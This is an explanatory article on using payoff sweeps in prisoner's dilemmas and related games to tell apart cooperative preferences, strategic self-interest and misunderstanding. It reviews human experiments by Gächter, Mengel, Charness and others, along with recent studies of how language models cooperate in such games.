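# Varying payoffs in a fixed game to separate cooperative motivation from strategy and skill

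## Why change the payoffs and leave the game alone

Experimenters can investigate why an agent cooperates by varying the payoffs of a fixed game. The agent may be a person, a program that learns from rewards, or a language model. The experimenter keeps the rules, wording and available actions the same, changes only the payoff for each outcome, and records whether cooperation rises, falls or doesn't change. A set of conditions that differ only in their payoffs is called a payoff sweep. Some experimenters add a control version in which everyone's interests coincide, so that a player who still fails to cooperate has probably not understood the task.

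The method is useful because a single cooperative choice has too many possible explanations. Suppose Ann and a stranger sit in separate rooms and each press one of two buttons, C or D. If both press C, each receives $3. If both press D, each receives $1. If only one presses D, that person receives $5 and the other receives nothing. Ann presses C. She may want the stranger to have money. She may expect to meet him again and hope that pressing C now will lead him to press C then. She may think that he reasons as she does and will press whatever she presses. She may habitually pick the friendly-looking option, and a language model in her place might pick it because of how the prompt describes the game. Or she may have misread the payoffs and think that C pays her more.

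A cooperative disposition is a tendency to cooperate that does not depend on the agent's own expected gain, such as one that comes from concern for others or from habit. Cooperation is strategic when an agent chooses it because it expects to gain. Competence is the ability to understand the task and carry out the actions that serve a given aim. Beliefs about the other player also matter, since selfish and generous players both have to guess what their partner will do.

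Some people may cooperate because they misunderstand the game. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, put people in groups of five and gave each person 60 tokens a round. A token was worth one cent to a person who kept it, or half a cent to every member if contributed, so contributing earned the group more money but the contributor less. Some groups received what they earned. Others were paid the same way but also saw how their earnings ranked within the group. A third set was paid by rank alone, so selfish play was still the best strategy, but the group could gain nothing from contributions. On average, 72% of people contributed something in a given round under the ordinary rules, 57% when they also saw their rank, and 26% when rank determined their pay. Andreoni attributed the 26%, about a third of all cooperation, to confusion and the drop from 57% to 26%, about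 43% of all cooperation, to kindness, while the remainder could be either.

Quizzing participants beforehand does not settle whether they understand the incentives. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, cite an experiment whose participants had to answer questions about the incentives correctly before they could start. Afterwards, 74% of them still got a different question wrong. It asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a round depends on what the others contribute, which it does not. The original experimenters considered that question irrelevant and counted at most 4% of participants as confused.

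A player's beliefs about the other player can also lead to cooperation that looks like generosity. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), nine language models played a single round of a game with the same structure as Ann's. With no information about the other player, eight of the nine chose D almost every time. When the prompt described the other player as 100% similar, six of them chose C every time. In their written reasoning, the models mostly worked out what was best for themselves if a similar player made the same choice, and they rarely mentioned joint welfare.

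Players may also cooperate out of habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which six players pay into a pool for ten rounds, and a catastrophe may wipe out everyone's savings if the pool misses its target. When the chance of catastrophe is zero, a contribution costs the contributor money and helps nobody, so neither concern for the group nor fear of loss can explain it. Four of five language models contributed anyway. Neutral wording made no difference, though most models contributed less when the prompt stated that only their own cash mattered. When asked separately, several models could identify which strategy paid better at different levels of risk, but they still contributed about the same amount at each level.

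### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

Ann's game is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of a football team whose players all want to win, but if the club pays a bonus for each goal, each also wants to be the one who scores. In a common-interest game, the same outcome is best for every player. Some researchers use a narrower definition. The cooperative games in *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for AI models, give all players identical rewards.

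More specifically, Ann's game is a prisoner's dilemma. Four letters stand for its payoffs. T is the temptation, what a player gets for defecting (pressing D) on someone who cooperates. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. In Ann's game T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Two conditions define the dilemma:

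- T > R > P > S. If the stranger cooperates, Ann earns more by defecting (5 against 3). If he defects, she again earns more by defecting (1 against 0). The same holds for him, yet both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.
- 2R > T + S. Without this condition, two players who meet repeatedly could do as well or better by taking turns at exploiting each other. Here mutual cooperation brings 6 over two rounds, and taking turns brings 5.

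How often the players meet changes what a self-interested player should do. In a one-shot game they meet only once, and defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does. In a finitely repeated game they know the number of rounds. The last round is like a one-shot game, so both should defect in it. Nothing done in the round before can change that, so both should defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Real people do not follow this argument very far. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that people in long games of known length behave much as they do in games of unknown length, except in the final few rounds.

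In an indefinitely repeated game, players don't know which round will be the last. After each round, the same two players play another with probability δ, the continuation probability. At δ = 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average. One complete game with one partner is called a supergame. A player who defects now may lose the partner's cooperation later, so a purely selfish player can have good reason to cooperate if δ is high enough. How high it must be depends on the payoffs.

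The distinction is almost as old as the game. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and they did not defect in every round. The mathematician John Nash replied that the result was no evidence of what would be rational in a single round.

### Four payoffs, two numbers

For comparing games, four payoffs are more than one needs. Subtract P from each of them, so that mutual defection is worth 0, then divide by R − P, so that mutual cooperation is worth 1. Defecting on a cooperator is now worth 1 + g and cooperating with a defector is worth −ℓ, where

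g = (T − R) / (R − P) and ℓ = (P − S) / (R − P).

g is the normalised gain from defecting on a cooperator, and ℓ is the normalised loss from cooperating with a defector. In Ann's game, g = (5 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 1 and ℓ = (1 − 0) / (3 − 1) = 0.5. She gains as much from defecting on a cooperator as the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and loses half that much from cooperating with a defector. The condition 2R > T + S becomes g − ℓ < 1. Researchers have also built single-number indices of cooperativeness from the same payoff differences.

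Multiplying every payoff by ten, or adding the same amount to each, leaves both numbers where they were:

| Payoffs | T | R | P | S | g | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2/2 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Times ten | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20/20 = 1 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| Plus seven | 12 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 2/2 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

This holds for any positive affine rescaling, which replaces each payoff X with aX + b for some positive a. The constant b drops out of every difference, and a cancels in each fraction.

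That is arithmetic, and predicting behaviour from it takes a further assumption. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. The payoffs must be the agent's whole utility, and the agent must not react to the numbers themselves. The prediction still holds for an agent that also cares about the other player's payoff, because that payoff grows by the same factor. But suppose Ann gets a private satisfaction from cooperating that is worth $2.50 to her. When she expects the stranger to cooperate, this outweighs the $2 she could gain by defecting. If the payoffs are multiplied by ten, she could gain $20 by defecting, while the satisfaction is still worth $2.50.

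The assumption holds reasonably well for people in the laboratory, at least at the usual stakes. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. They tested whether the factors that convert each experiment's payoffs into g and ℓ had a separate effect on first-round cooperation, and found no significant effect in the first, seventh or fifteenth supergame. However, Han and colleagues found that rescaling alone considerably shifted language models' cooperation.

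### Reading a payoff sweep

Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, separates the game form, the game protocol and the game, which people often conflate. The game form specifies who can do what, when, and with what knowledge. Adding the material payoffs gives a game protocol, and adding the players' preferences gives a game in the theorist's sense. A payoff sweep keeps the form and changes the protocol so that the experimenter can try to infer the preferences. Weibull warns that such a test always bears on preferences, rationality and knowledge together. For instance, early experimenters predicted that a person who can propose how to split a sum of money will offer very little, and that the responder will accept. When proposers offered more, experimenters took this as evidence against the equilibrium theory behind the prediction. But the prediction also assumed that responders prefer a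 little money to none and that proposers know this, and either assumption could have been false.

The table gives the predicted change in cooperation for four idealised agents in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, at payoffs where each agent is close to switching between cooperation and defection, if it can switch at all. The welfare weight α is how much an agent values one unit of the other's payoff relative to one unit of its own. In the common-interest version, each player receives half of the joint total, so each gets 3 if both cooperate, 2.50 if only one does, and 1 if neither does.

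| Agent | Higher T | Lower S | Higher δ | All payoffs × 10 | Common interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | no change | no change | no change | no change | cooperates |
| Competent, self-interested | less | less | more | no change | cooperates |
| Positive welfare weight α | less if it expects cooperation, more if it expects defection | more if it expects cooperation, less if it expects defection | more, unless it cooperates already | no change | cooperates |
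| Does not understand | no reliable pattern | no reliable pattern | no reliable pattern | no reliable pattern | keeps making mistakes |

In a one-shot game the self-interested agent simply defects, however T and S change within the limits of the dilemma.

The entries for the agent with a positive welfare weight look odd because T and S are also the other player's payoffs. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, models such an agent as maximising its own payoff plus α times the other player's. In a single round, if it expects the other player to cooperate, it does best to cooperate when α is at least (T − R) / (R − S). If it expects the other player to defect, the threshold is (P − S) / (T − P). In Ann's game these thresholds are 0.67 and 0.25. Raising T to 5.50 changes them to 0.83 and 0.22. Defecting on a cooperator now earns the agent more, but cooperating with a defector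 also gives the defector more, which an altruist values.

Different motives can still produce the same choices. An agent with α = 1, which values the stranger's dollar as much as its own, will cooperate with an expected cooperator in every prisoner's dilemma where 2R > T + S. If it always expects cooperation, no change to the payoffs that preserves this inequality will distinguish it from an unconditional cooperator. This is why the range of a sweep matters. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) grades an AI model's cooperative bias by the incentive needed to override it. A moderate incentive overrides a weak bias, a very high one overrides a strong bias, and no incentive overrides an extreme bias. A sweep over small incentives therefore cannot distinguish a strong bias from an extreme one.

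Self-interest and concern for others can also produce the same behavior, since either can make an agent cooperate less when T rises and more when δ rises. Removing future rounds helps to tell them apart. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Reuben and Suetens in which players could make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last. Players cooperated more when it was not, and very few cooperated in a last round even when they knew that the other player was cooperating. Most of the cooperation in earlier rounds must therefore have been strategic.

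Beliefs are harder to hold fixed. For example, two players might both have α = 0.5 in a game with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. If each expects the other to cooperate, cooperating is worth 4.5 to each of them and defecting is worth 4. If each expects the other to defect, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 3. So the same players with the same payoffs may both cooperate or both defect, and their expectations are correct either way. Hashidate shows that this can happen when the loss from being exploited, P − S, is larger than the temptation, T − R. A difference in cooperation between two groups therefore need not reflect a difference in how much they care. Changing the payoffs may also change what players expect of each other, in which case part of their response is due to the change in beliefs.

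The common-interest column is the best check on competence, but it has two limitations. First, the result depends on which common-interest game is used. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but one who tries it alone gets nothing, while hares are a safe catch. A competent hunter who doubts the other will hunt hares, even though both want the same outcome. When players split the joint total of Ann's game, this doubt doesn't matter, because cooperating is better whatever the other does. Second, an agent that always presses C will pass without understanding anything. The zero-risk condition of Huynh and colleagues is a natural complement because contributing there helps no one.

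Teams can also fail when their members are able to do the task. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) instructed teams of language models to maximise the team's revenue in a task where passing on information cost the sender nothing. Teams of OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result. They reached 95% when a program answered every request for information for the models, and 15% when a program made the requests and the models had to answer. The models could evidently do the work, and their teams fell short because they did not pass on the information their teammates needed.

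## One-shot prisoner's dilemmas with one incentive changed at a time

Many people cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas even though defecting would earn them more, and the share who cooperate depends on the payoffs. They could be responding to how much they would gain by defecting against a cooperator, how much they would lose by cooperating with a defector, or how much better mutual cooperation is than mutual defection.

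It is hard to change only one of these incentives. If Ann's payoff for mutual cooperation (R) goes up by a dollar, she gains a dollar more from mutual cooperation relative to mutual defection, but she also gains a dollar less from defecting on a cooperator. An experimenter who raises R and sees more cooperation can't tell which change was responsible.

### Six ways to measure a dilemma

Researchers have built various indices from the four payoffs, and *A Taxonomy of Prisoner's Dilemma Indexes*, by Stivers, Murphy and colleagues, sorts them into families. Probably the best known is Anatol Rapoport's K-index, which divides the benefit of mutual cooperation, R − P, by the difference between the best and worst payoffs, T − S. The fear index divides P − S by that same difference, and the greed index divides T − R by it. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) instead divides each payoff difference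 by a single payoff. RISK is the loss from cooperating with a defector as a share of the mutual-defection payoff, P. TEMPT is the gain from defecting on a cooperator as a share of T, and EFF (for efficiency) is the benefit of mutual cooperation as a share of R.

The table shows all six for two games from an experiment by Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*. In G1, T = 600, R = 500, P = 200 and S = 90. In G8, T = 800, R = 500, P = 400 and S = 40.

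| Index | Formula | G1 | G8 | G1 with 100 added to every payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (R − P) / (T − S) | 300/510 = 0.59 | 100/760 = 0.13 | 300/510 = 0.59 |
| Fear | (P − S) / (T − S) | 110/510 = 0.22 | 360/760 = 0.47 | 110/510 = 0.22 |
| Greed | (T − R) / (T − S) | 100/510 = 0.20 | 300/760 = 0.39 | 100/510 = 0.20 |
| RISK | (P − S) / P | 110/200 = 0.55 | 360/400 = 0.90 | 110/300 = 0.37 |
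| TEMPT | (T − R) / T | 100/600 = 0.17 | 300/800 = 0.38 | 100/700 = 0.14 |
| EFF | (R − P) / R | 300/500 = 0.60 | 100/500 = 0.20 | 300/600 = 0.50 |

Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves all six indices unchanged, but adding a constant changes RISK, TEMPT and EFF. This matters because experimenters usually pay a participation fee. Some of the online workers in this experiment received a dollar, worth 100 tokens in the game. For a worker who counts that dollar as part of the outcome, G1 has a RISK of 0.37.

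K, fear and greed always add up to 1, so only two of them can vary freely. K = 1 / (1 + g + ℓ), where g is the normalised gain and ℓ is the normalised loss. RISK, TEMPT and EFF can all vary independently, but only because using them assumes that the zero point of the payoffs is meaningful.

Since K depends only on the sum of g and ℓ, two games can have the same K and quite different incentives. Ann's game (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) has K = 0.4. So does a game with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. If Ann thinks that the stranger will cooperate with probability q, cooperating costs her on average

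q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S).

Cooperating costs the player an expected 1 + q dollars in her own game and 2 − q dollars in the other, where q is the probability she assigns to the stranger cooperating. If she is confident that he will cooperate, cooperating is cheaper in the second game, and if she expects him to defect, it is cheaper in the first. Moisan, Ten Brincke and colleagues (2018), in *Not all Prisoner's Dilemma games are equal*, had people play several prisoner's dilemmas and found that cooperation rates differed between games with the same K. They also measured each player's social preferences. These preferences made no difference to cooperation for some payoffs, left nice people open to exploitation for others, and consistently benefited nice people for the rest.

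### Does the risk of exploitation hold people back?

Mengel compared 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. RISK best explained why cooperation rates differed between one-shot games, while TEMPT best explained why they differed between finitely repeated games. In an LSE blog post, Mengel concluded that people mostly fail to cooperate because they worry about being exploited, and that policymakers would do better to reduce this risk than the temptation.

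Mengel uses the final of the television show *Golden Balls* as an example. Two contestants each choose to split a jackpot or steal it. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants cooperate surprisingly often, and Mengel points out that splitting carries no risk, since a contestant gets nothing either way if the other steals. But EFF is also at its maximum of 1, because mutual defection pays nothing, so the high cooperation rate would be just as expected if people cared about the benefit of mutual cooperation. The game also isn't strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because P equals S.

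Mengel's data include other games of this kind. Gächter and colleagues reran the regression on the 73 games in which people played once or met a new partner each time. They then dropped the games that fail one or both of the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. A coefficient of −0.255 means cooperation is about 2.6 percentage points lower when the index is 0.1 higher. Standard errors are in brackets.

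| Games included | Number | RISK | TEMPT | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | −0.255 (0.061) | 0.003 (0.080) | 0.291 (0.089) |
| T > R > P > S | 66 | −0.142 (0.074) | 0.050 (0.084) | 0.360 (0.096) |
| Both conditions | 36 | −0.045 (0.123) | −0.492 (0.305) | 0.301 (0.149) |
| T > R > P > S but 2R ≤ T + S | 30 | −0.178 (0.105) | −0.165 (0.179) | 0.443 (0.122) |

With both conditions imposed, most of the effect of RISK disappears. Gächter and colleagues suggest a reason. When T + S is larger than 2R, the joint total is largest when one player exploits the other. Lowering RISK by raising S increases that total further, so people who care about the total have more reason to cooperate even if the other player defects. The extra cooperation may then come from a concern for efficiency rather than from the lower risk.

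They also caution that only half the games remain, which is a serious limitation. The standard error for RISK has doubled, and the 95% confidence interval, roughly −0.30 to 0.21, still includes Mengel's original estimate. Even EFF is only marginally significant in the 36 games.

Another weakness of a meta-study is that the original experimenters chose their payoffs for their own reasons and also used different instructions, wording and participant pools. A single experiment can keep the instructions, wording and participant pool fixed while varying the payoffs.

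### One payoff, two incentives

In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) varied only R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, 348 people made one choice each. T was always $7, P was $2 and S was $1, while R was $3, $4, $5 or $6 depending on the session. As R increased, cooperation rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and 60%.

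These differences are large, and each person saw only one game, so people clearly respond to payoffs even without another game for comparison. But raising R from $3 to $6 both raises EFF from 0.33 to 0.67 and lowers TEMPT from 0.57 to 0.14. The title attributes the result to the social surplus, meaning the joint benefit of cooperating, but a weaker temptation would also explain it. The games with R = $3 and R = $4 also fail the condition 2R > T + S, since T + S is $8.

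Participants also expected more cooperation when R was higher. After choosing, they guessed how many people had cooperated and earned $3 for a guess within five percentage points. Because their guesses might have risen with R only because cooperators assume others are like them, Charness and colleagues asked 199 new people, who never played, to guess the cooperation rates from the instructions alone. These guesses also rose with R, so people expect a higher R to make others more cooperative even when they have no choice of their own to justify.

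Other experiments also changed more than one incentive at once. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016) had people play 11 games that differed only in P, without telling them any results between games. Cooperation fell as P rose, but a higher P both increases RISK and lowers EFF. Schmidt and colleagues (2001) varied R and P while holding T and S fixed, and found that fear and greed had effects of similar size. But with T and S fixed, greed increases only when R falls and fear only when P rises, and either change also lowers EFF.

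Ahn and colleagues (2001) came closest to separating the incentives. They kept R and P fixed, which also fixed EFF, and varied T and S between high and low values across four games. Greed had a larger effect than fear. But participants learned the result of each game before playing the next, and these results affected later choices. Someone who has just lost money to a defector may defect in the next game regardless of its payoffs.

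### Fifteen games, then eight

Gächter and colleagues first ran a preliminary experiment in which 62 students at the University of Nottingham played 15 prisoner's dilemmas, all of which met both conditions. The students saw no results until the end and were paid for one game picked at random. Between 37% and 77% cooperated, depending on the game. Cooperation rates correlated strongly with EFF (rank correlation 0.90). They did not correlate with RISK (0.00), and their correlation with TEMPT was weak and statistically insignificant (−0.27).

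Games with the same RISK could differ greatly in how much money a cooperator stood to lose to a defector. Two of the games had T = £12, R = £10.80 and S = £0. In one of them P was £0.20 and 77% cooperated, while in the other P was £8 and 44% did. RISK is 1.00 in both, because cooperating with a defector loses the whole of P, but that loss is £0.20 in one game and £8 in the other. A student who was afraid of losing money to a defector would have had much more reason to defect when P was £8, and any resulting defection would have appeared in the analysis as an effect of EFF. The normalised loss ℓ does differ between the two games, at 0.02 and 2.86. Across the games, excluding two with extreme values, cooperation had a rank correlation of −0.75 with ℓ and −0.51 with g. Since ℓ and g tended to rise and fall together in these games, their separate effects are hard to tell apart.

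For their first main experiment, Gächter and colleagues constructed eight games, one for each combination of low and high RISK, TEMPT and EFF. R is always 500, T is 600 or 800, P is 200 or 400, and S is 45% or 10% of P. They recruited 162 students at Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and had each of them play all eight games. The two choices appeared on screen as A and B, and the letter for cooperation varied from game to game. Before each choice, participants had to answer eight questions about the payoffs correctly. They also stated how likely they thought the other player was to choose A. Again they saw no results until the end, when one randomly chosen game determined their pay.

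In a second experiment, 1,609 other Mechanical Turk workers each played only one of the eight games. The last three columns give the percentage who cooperated.

| Game | T, R, P, S | RISK | TEMPT | EFF | g | ℓ | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 600, 500, 200, 90 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 49 | 59 | 61 |
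| G2 | 600, 500, 200, 20 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| G3 | 800, 500, 200, 90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 36 | 47 | 59 |
| G4 | 800, 500, 200, 20 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 38 | 40 | 53 |
| G5 | 600, 500, 400, 180 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 38 | 50 | 47 |
| G6 | 600, 500, 400, 40 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.60 | 33 | 48 | 50 |
| G7 | 800, 500, 400, 180 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 2.20 | 28 | 45 | 56 |
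| G8 | 800, 500, 400, 40 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 3.60 | 28 | 42 | 53 |

Averaging over the four games at each level gives the effect of each index in percentage points:

| Change | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISK from 0.55 to 0.90 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| TEMPT from 0.17 to 0.38 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| EFF from 0.20 to 0.60 | +10 | +5 | +8 |

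In the regressions, which also control for factors such as age and task order, RISK had no significant effect in any group, while EFF had a significant effect in all three. TEMPT had a significant effect among people who played eight games but not among those who played one.

Among the students who played all eight games, 8% always cooperated and 25% always defected. Among the online workers who did, 13% always cooperated and 17% always defected. Those who always cooperated may be unconditional cooperators, or they may defect when payoffs are more extreme than these. Some of them expected little cooperation from others, so they were probably not just reciprocating the cooperation they expected. About two thirds of participants switched between cooperating and defecting, which neither an unconditional cooperator nor a purely selfish player who understands the game would do.

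Some of this switching was inconsistent. About a third of participants cooperated at least once in a game with higher TEMPT but defected in an otherwise identical game with lower TEMPT. Only 24% of the students and 16% of the online workers had no such reversals for TEMPT, RISK or EFF. The averages therefore describe people who respond to payoffs, but quite noisily.

Participants also expected more cooperation when EFF was high and less when TEMPT was high. Students put the chance that the other player would cooperate about six percentage points higher when EFF was 0.60 than when it was 0.20. Gächter and colleagues estimate that changed expectations account for 37% of EFF's effect on the students' cooperation and 21% of TEMPT's. For the online workers who played eight games, the figures are 23% and 15%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions, including that nothing else affects both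 expectations and choices. Choices may also affect expectations, since a person who has decided to cooperate may then predict that others will too.

The normalised payoff a player expects to give up by cooperating is g times their stated probability that the other player cooperates, plus ℓ times the probability that the other defects. In all three groups, people cooperated significantly less when this amount was larger. The loss from meeting a defector may therefore play some part, even though RISK has no clear effect of its own.

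### What "only EFF matters" depends on

Gächter and colleagues conclude that the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection is the only incentive with a robust effect, but two features of the results complicate this conclusion.

Among the online workers who played a single game, the higher EFF raised cooperation when TEMPT was low, from 47% in G5 to 61% in G1 and from 50% in G6 to 64% in G2. When TEMPT was high, cooperation rose only from 56% in G7 to 59% in G3, and did not rise between G8 and G4. EFF's average effect of eight points therefore comes almost entirely from the low-temptation games. TEMPT's average effect was zero, but higher temptation went with less cooperation when EFF was high and slightly more when EFF was low. None of the individual TEMPT comparisons is significant after correcting for the number of tests.

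The other complication is the choice of indices. Lowering EFF in this design means raising P and S together, which increases both g and ℓ. Games G3 to G6 all have a g of 1, while ℓ rises from 0.37 to 3.60. If EFF mattered separately from g, cooperation should be higher in G3 and G4 than in G5 and G6. Among the students, it was 36% in G3 and 38% in G4, compared with 38% in G5 and 33% in G6. Among the online workers who played eight games, it was slightly lower in G3 and G4. Cooperation fell more clearly as g rose. On average, 47% of the students cooperated when g was 0.33, 36% when it was 1 and 28% when it was 3. The results for people who played all eight games therefore fit a simpler description, which is that they cooperated less when the gain from defecting was larger relative to the benefit of mutual cooperation.

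The workers who played one game fit this description less well. They cooperated 63% of the time at g = 0.33, 52% at g = 1 and 55% at g = 3. In their own analysis of g and ℓ, Gächter and colleagues found no significant effect of ℓ in either main experiment. The effect of g was clearest in the high-EFF games, where it was marginally significant even among people who saw a single game. The researchers advise caution because they did not design the games to vary g and ℓ independently.

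### Seeing several games or only one

Each person plays every version of the game in a within-subject design, but only one version in a between-subject design, where the experimenter compares groups. For the online workers, the estimated effect of TEMPT was −0.506 within subjects and −0.032 between subjects. The gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This difference also changed the conclusions. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020), an earlier working paper from the same project, reported that temptation had the largest effect and recommended reducing it. The 2024 paper, which added the between-subject experiment, recommends increasing the benefits of mutual cooperation instead.

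Gächter and colleagues think the difference probably comes from attention. A person who sees T change from 600 to 800 notices the temptation, whereas a person who sees only 800 has nothing to compare it with. People's reactions to the letters A and B give this some support. When cooperation was called B, the workers who played one game were 31 percentage points less likely to cooperate, about four times the effect of EFF, although they too had passed the quiz on the payoffs. They also thought the other player was 55 points less likely to cooperate. Many of them seem to have picked A and assumed that everyone else would. Among people who played eight games, the letter had no significant effect on choices. Playing a series of games with different payoffs may have made them read the numbers more carefully.

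However, attention doesn't explain everything. P changed from game to game just as T did, so the contrast should have made EFF more noticeable too, but its estimated effect on online workers was about the same in both designs (0.145 and 0.179). Gächter and colleagues suggest that temptation appeals to self-interest, which people consider mainly when something draws their attention to it. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

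Experimenter demand is another possible explanation, since people who see payoffs change may feel that they are supposed to change their choices. If they reacted to any change, they should have responded to RISK as well, and they did not. But they might find it easier to guess what an experimenter expects when the reward for defecting goes up than when the payoff for unreciprocated cooperation goes down.

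Money is a less promising explanation, because the incentive was stronger in the experiment where TEMPT had no effect. Online workers in that experiment played one game, and the extra 200 tokens for defecting on a cooperator were worth 80 cents for certain. For online workers who played eight games, the extra tokens were worth $2, but each game had a one-in-eight chance of counting, so they were worth 25 cents on average.

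The workers who played one game were also older on average than those who played eight (38 against 34), and more of them worked full time (83% against 58%). In the eight-game experiment, 24% of the online workers dropped out before the end, which may have removed the least attentive. The students also responded to TEMPT, though only 2% of them dropped out, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

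Both designs can reveal something about preferences. Someone who cooperates at T = 600 and defects at T = 800 has shown roughly how much temptation makes them switch. Someone who sees only the second game might have the same preference but not see 800 as especially high. To separate attention from experimenter demand, an experimenter could show people a second payoff table without asking them to play it. They would see the contrast but have no earlier choice to adjust.

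### Why a larger mutual benefit might matter

Even if people do respond to the benefit of mutual cooperation, they may have several motives for doing so. A player may want to maximize the joint payoff. A player who dislikes unequal outcomes will prefer mutual cooperation and mutual defection to outcomes in which one player exploits the other, and will prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection more strongly as R − P grows. Gächter and colleagues also mention team reasoning, in which people ask what "we" should do, and magical thinking, in which people feel that their own cooperation makes the other player's more likely. Their experiments cannot separate these motives.

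Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to separate two of these motives by making mutual cooperation pay the players unequally. They used the same T, P and S as Charness and colleagues and had each participant play several games. When both players earned the same from mutual cooperation, people cooperated more as that amount rose from $3 to $4 to $6, as before. They then compared the game that paid both players $4 for mutual cooperation with one that paid one player $4 and the other $6. Mutual cooperation in the unequal game pays more in total and leaves neither player worse off. Yet players who stood to earn $4 cooperated significantly less when the other would earn $6. Players who stood to earn $6 cooperated 36% of the time, compared with 34.7% in the equal game, even though defecting on a cooperator gained them only $1 more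 rather than $3.

Schneider and Shields conclude that a dislike of inequality fits these choices better than a concern for the joint total. They also had people choose after learning that the other player had cooperated. Now the players who would earn $6 cooperated significantly more in the unequal game than in the equal one. Those who would earn $4 still cooperated slightly less, but the difference was no longer significant. Some of their reluctance in the original version may have come from doubt that the other player would cooperate.

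## From the payoffs given to the payoffs felt

A player who dislikes inequality and a player who wants the largest joint total can want different outcomes from the same payoff table. In 1978 the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut built this idea into interdependence theory, their account of how people interact when each affects what the other gets. They distinguish two payoff matrices. The given matrix contains the payoffs set by the situation, before the player considers anyone else. The effective matrix contains the same outcomes as the player values them after taking other considerations into account, and the player acts on this matrix. Kelley and Thibaut call the change from the given matrix to the effective matrix a transformation.

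Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Interest and Beyond*, give the example of two partners who want to see a film together but prefer different ones. Each partner's taste in films is part of the given matrix, while the wish to please the other or to be fair appears only in the effective matrix. In a laboratory game, the given matrix is the table of money payments.

Kelley and Thibaut also described transformations that involve timing. *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples* (Borden, 1983) illustrates these with household chores. One partner can announce that he will clean the flat, which changes what the other has left to decide, or the two can take turns. Neither is possible in a one-shot game with simultaneous choices, where a player can only revalue the outcomes.

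### One game, several aims

The table shows how Ann would value the four outcomes of her game (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) under different aims. The last column gives the game that results if the stranger has the same aim.

| Ann's aim | Both cooperate | Only Ann cooperates | Only Ann defects | Both defect | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | The original prisoner's dilemma |
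| Joint gain | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Common-interest game in which cooperating is always better |
| Equality (minus the gap between the payoffs) | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | Coordination game in which each wants to match the other |
| Relative advantage (own payoff minus the other's) | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | Zero-sum game in which defecting is always better |
| The other's gain | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Game in which cooperating is always better |

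If Ann cares only about equality, she is as content with $1 each as with $3 each, and she should cooperate if she thinks the stranger is more likely than not to do so. Few people are that indifferent to money. If she instead values her own payoff minus 50 cents for every dollar of difference between their payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to her, defecting on a cooperator 2.50, mutual defection 1, and being exploited −2.50. These values make the game a stag hunt, in which she wants to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, although the given payoffs don't reward reciprocating.

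A competitive player sees no dilemma, because mutual cooperation gives neither player an advantage over the other. Andreoni gave people this competitive aim by paying them only by rank. Competitive players may also fail the common-interest control despite understanding it. If both players always receive half of the joint total, neither can get ahead, so a competitive player has no reason to prefer cooperating.

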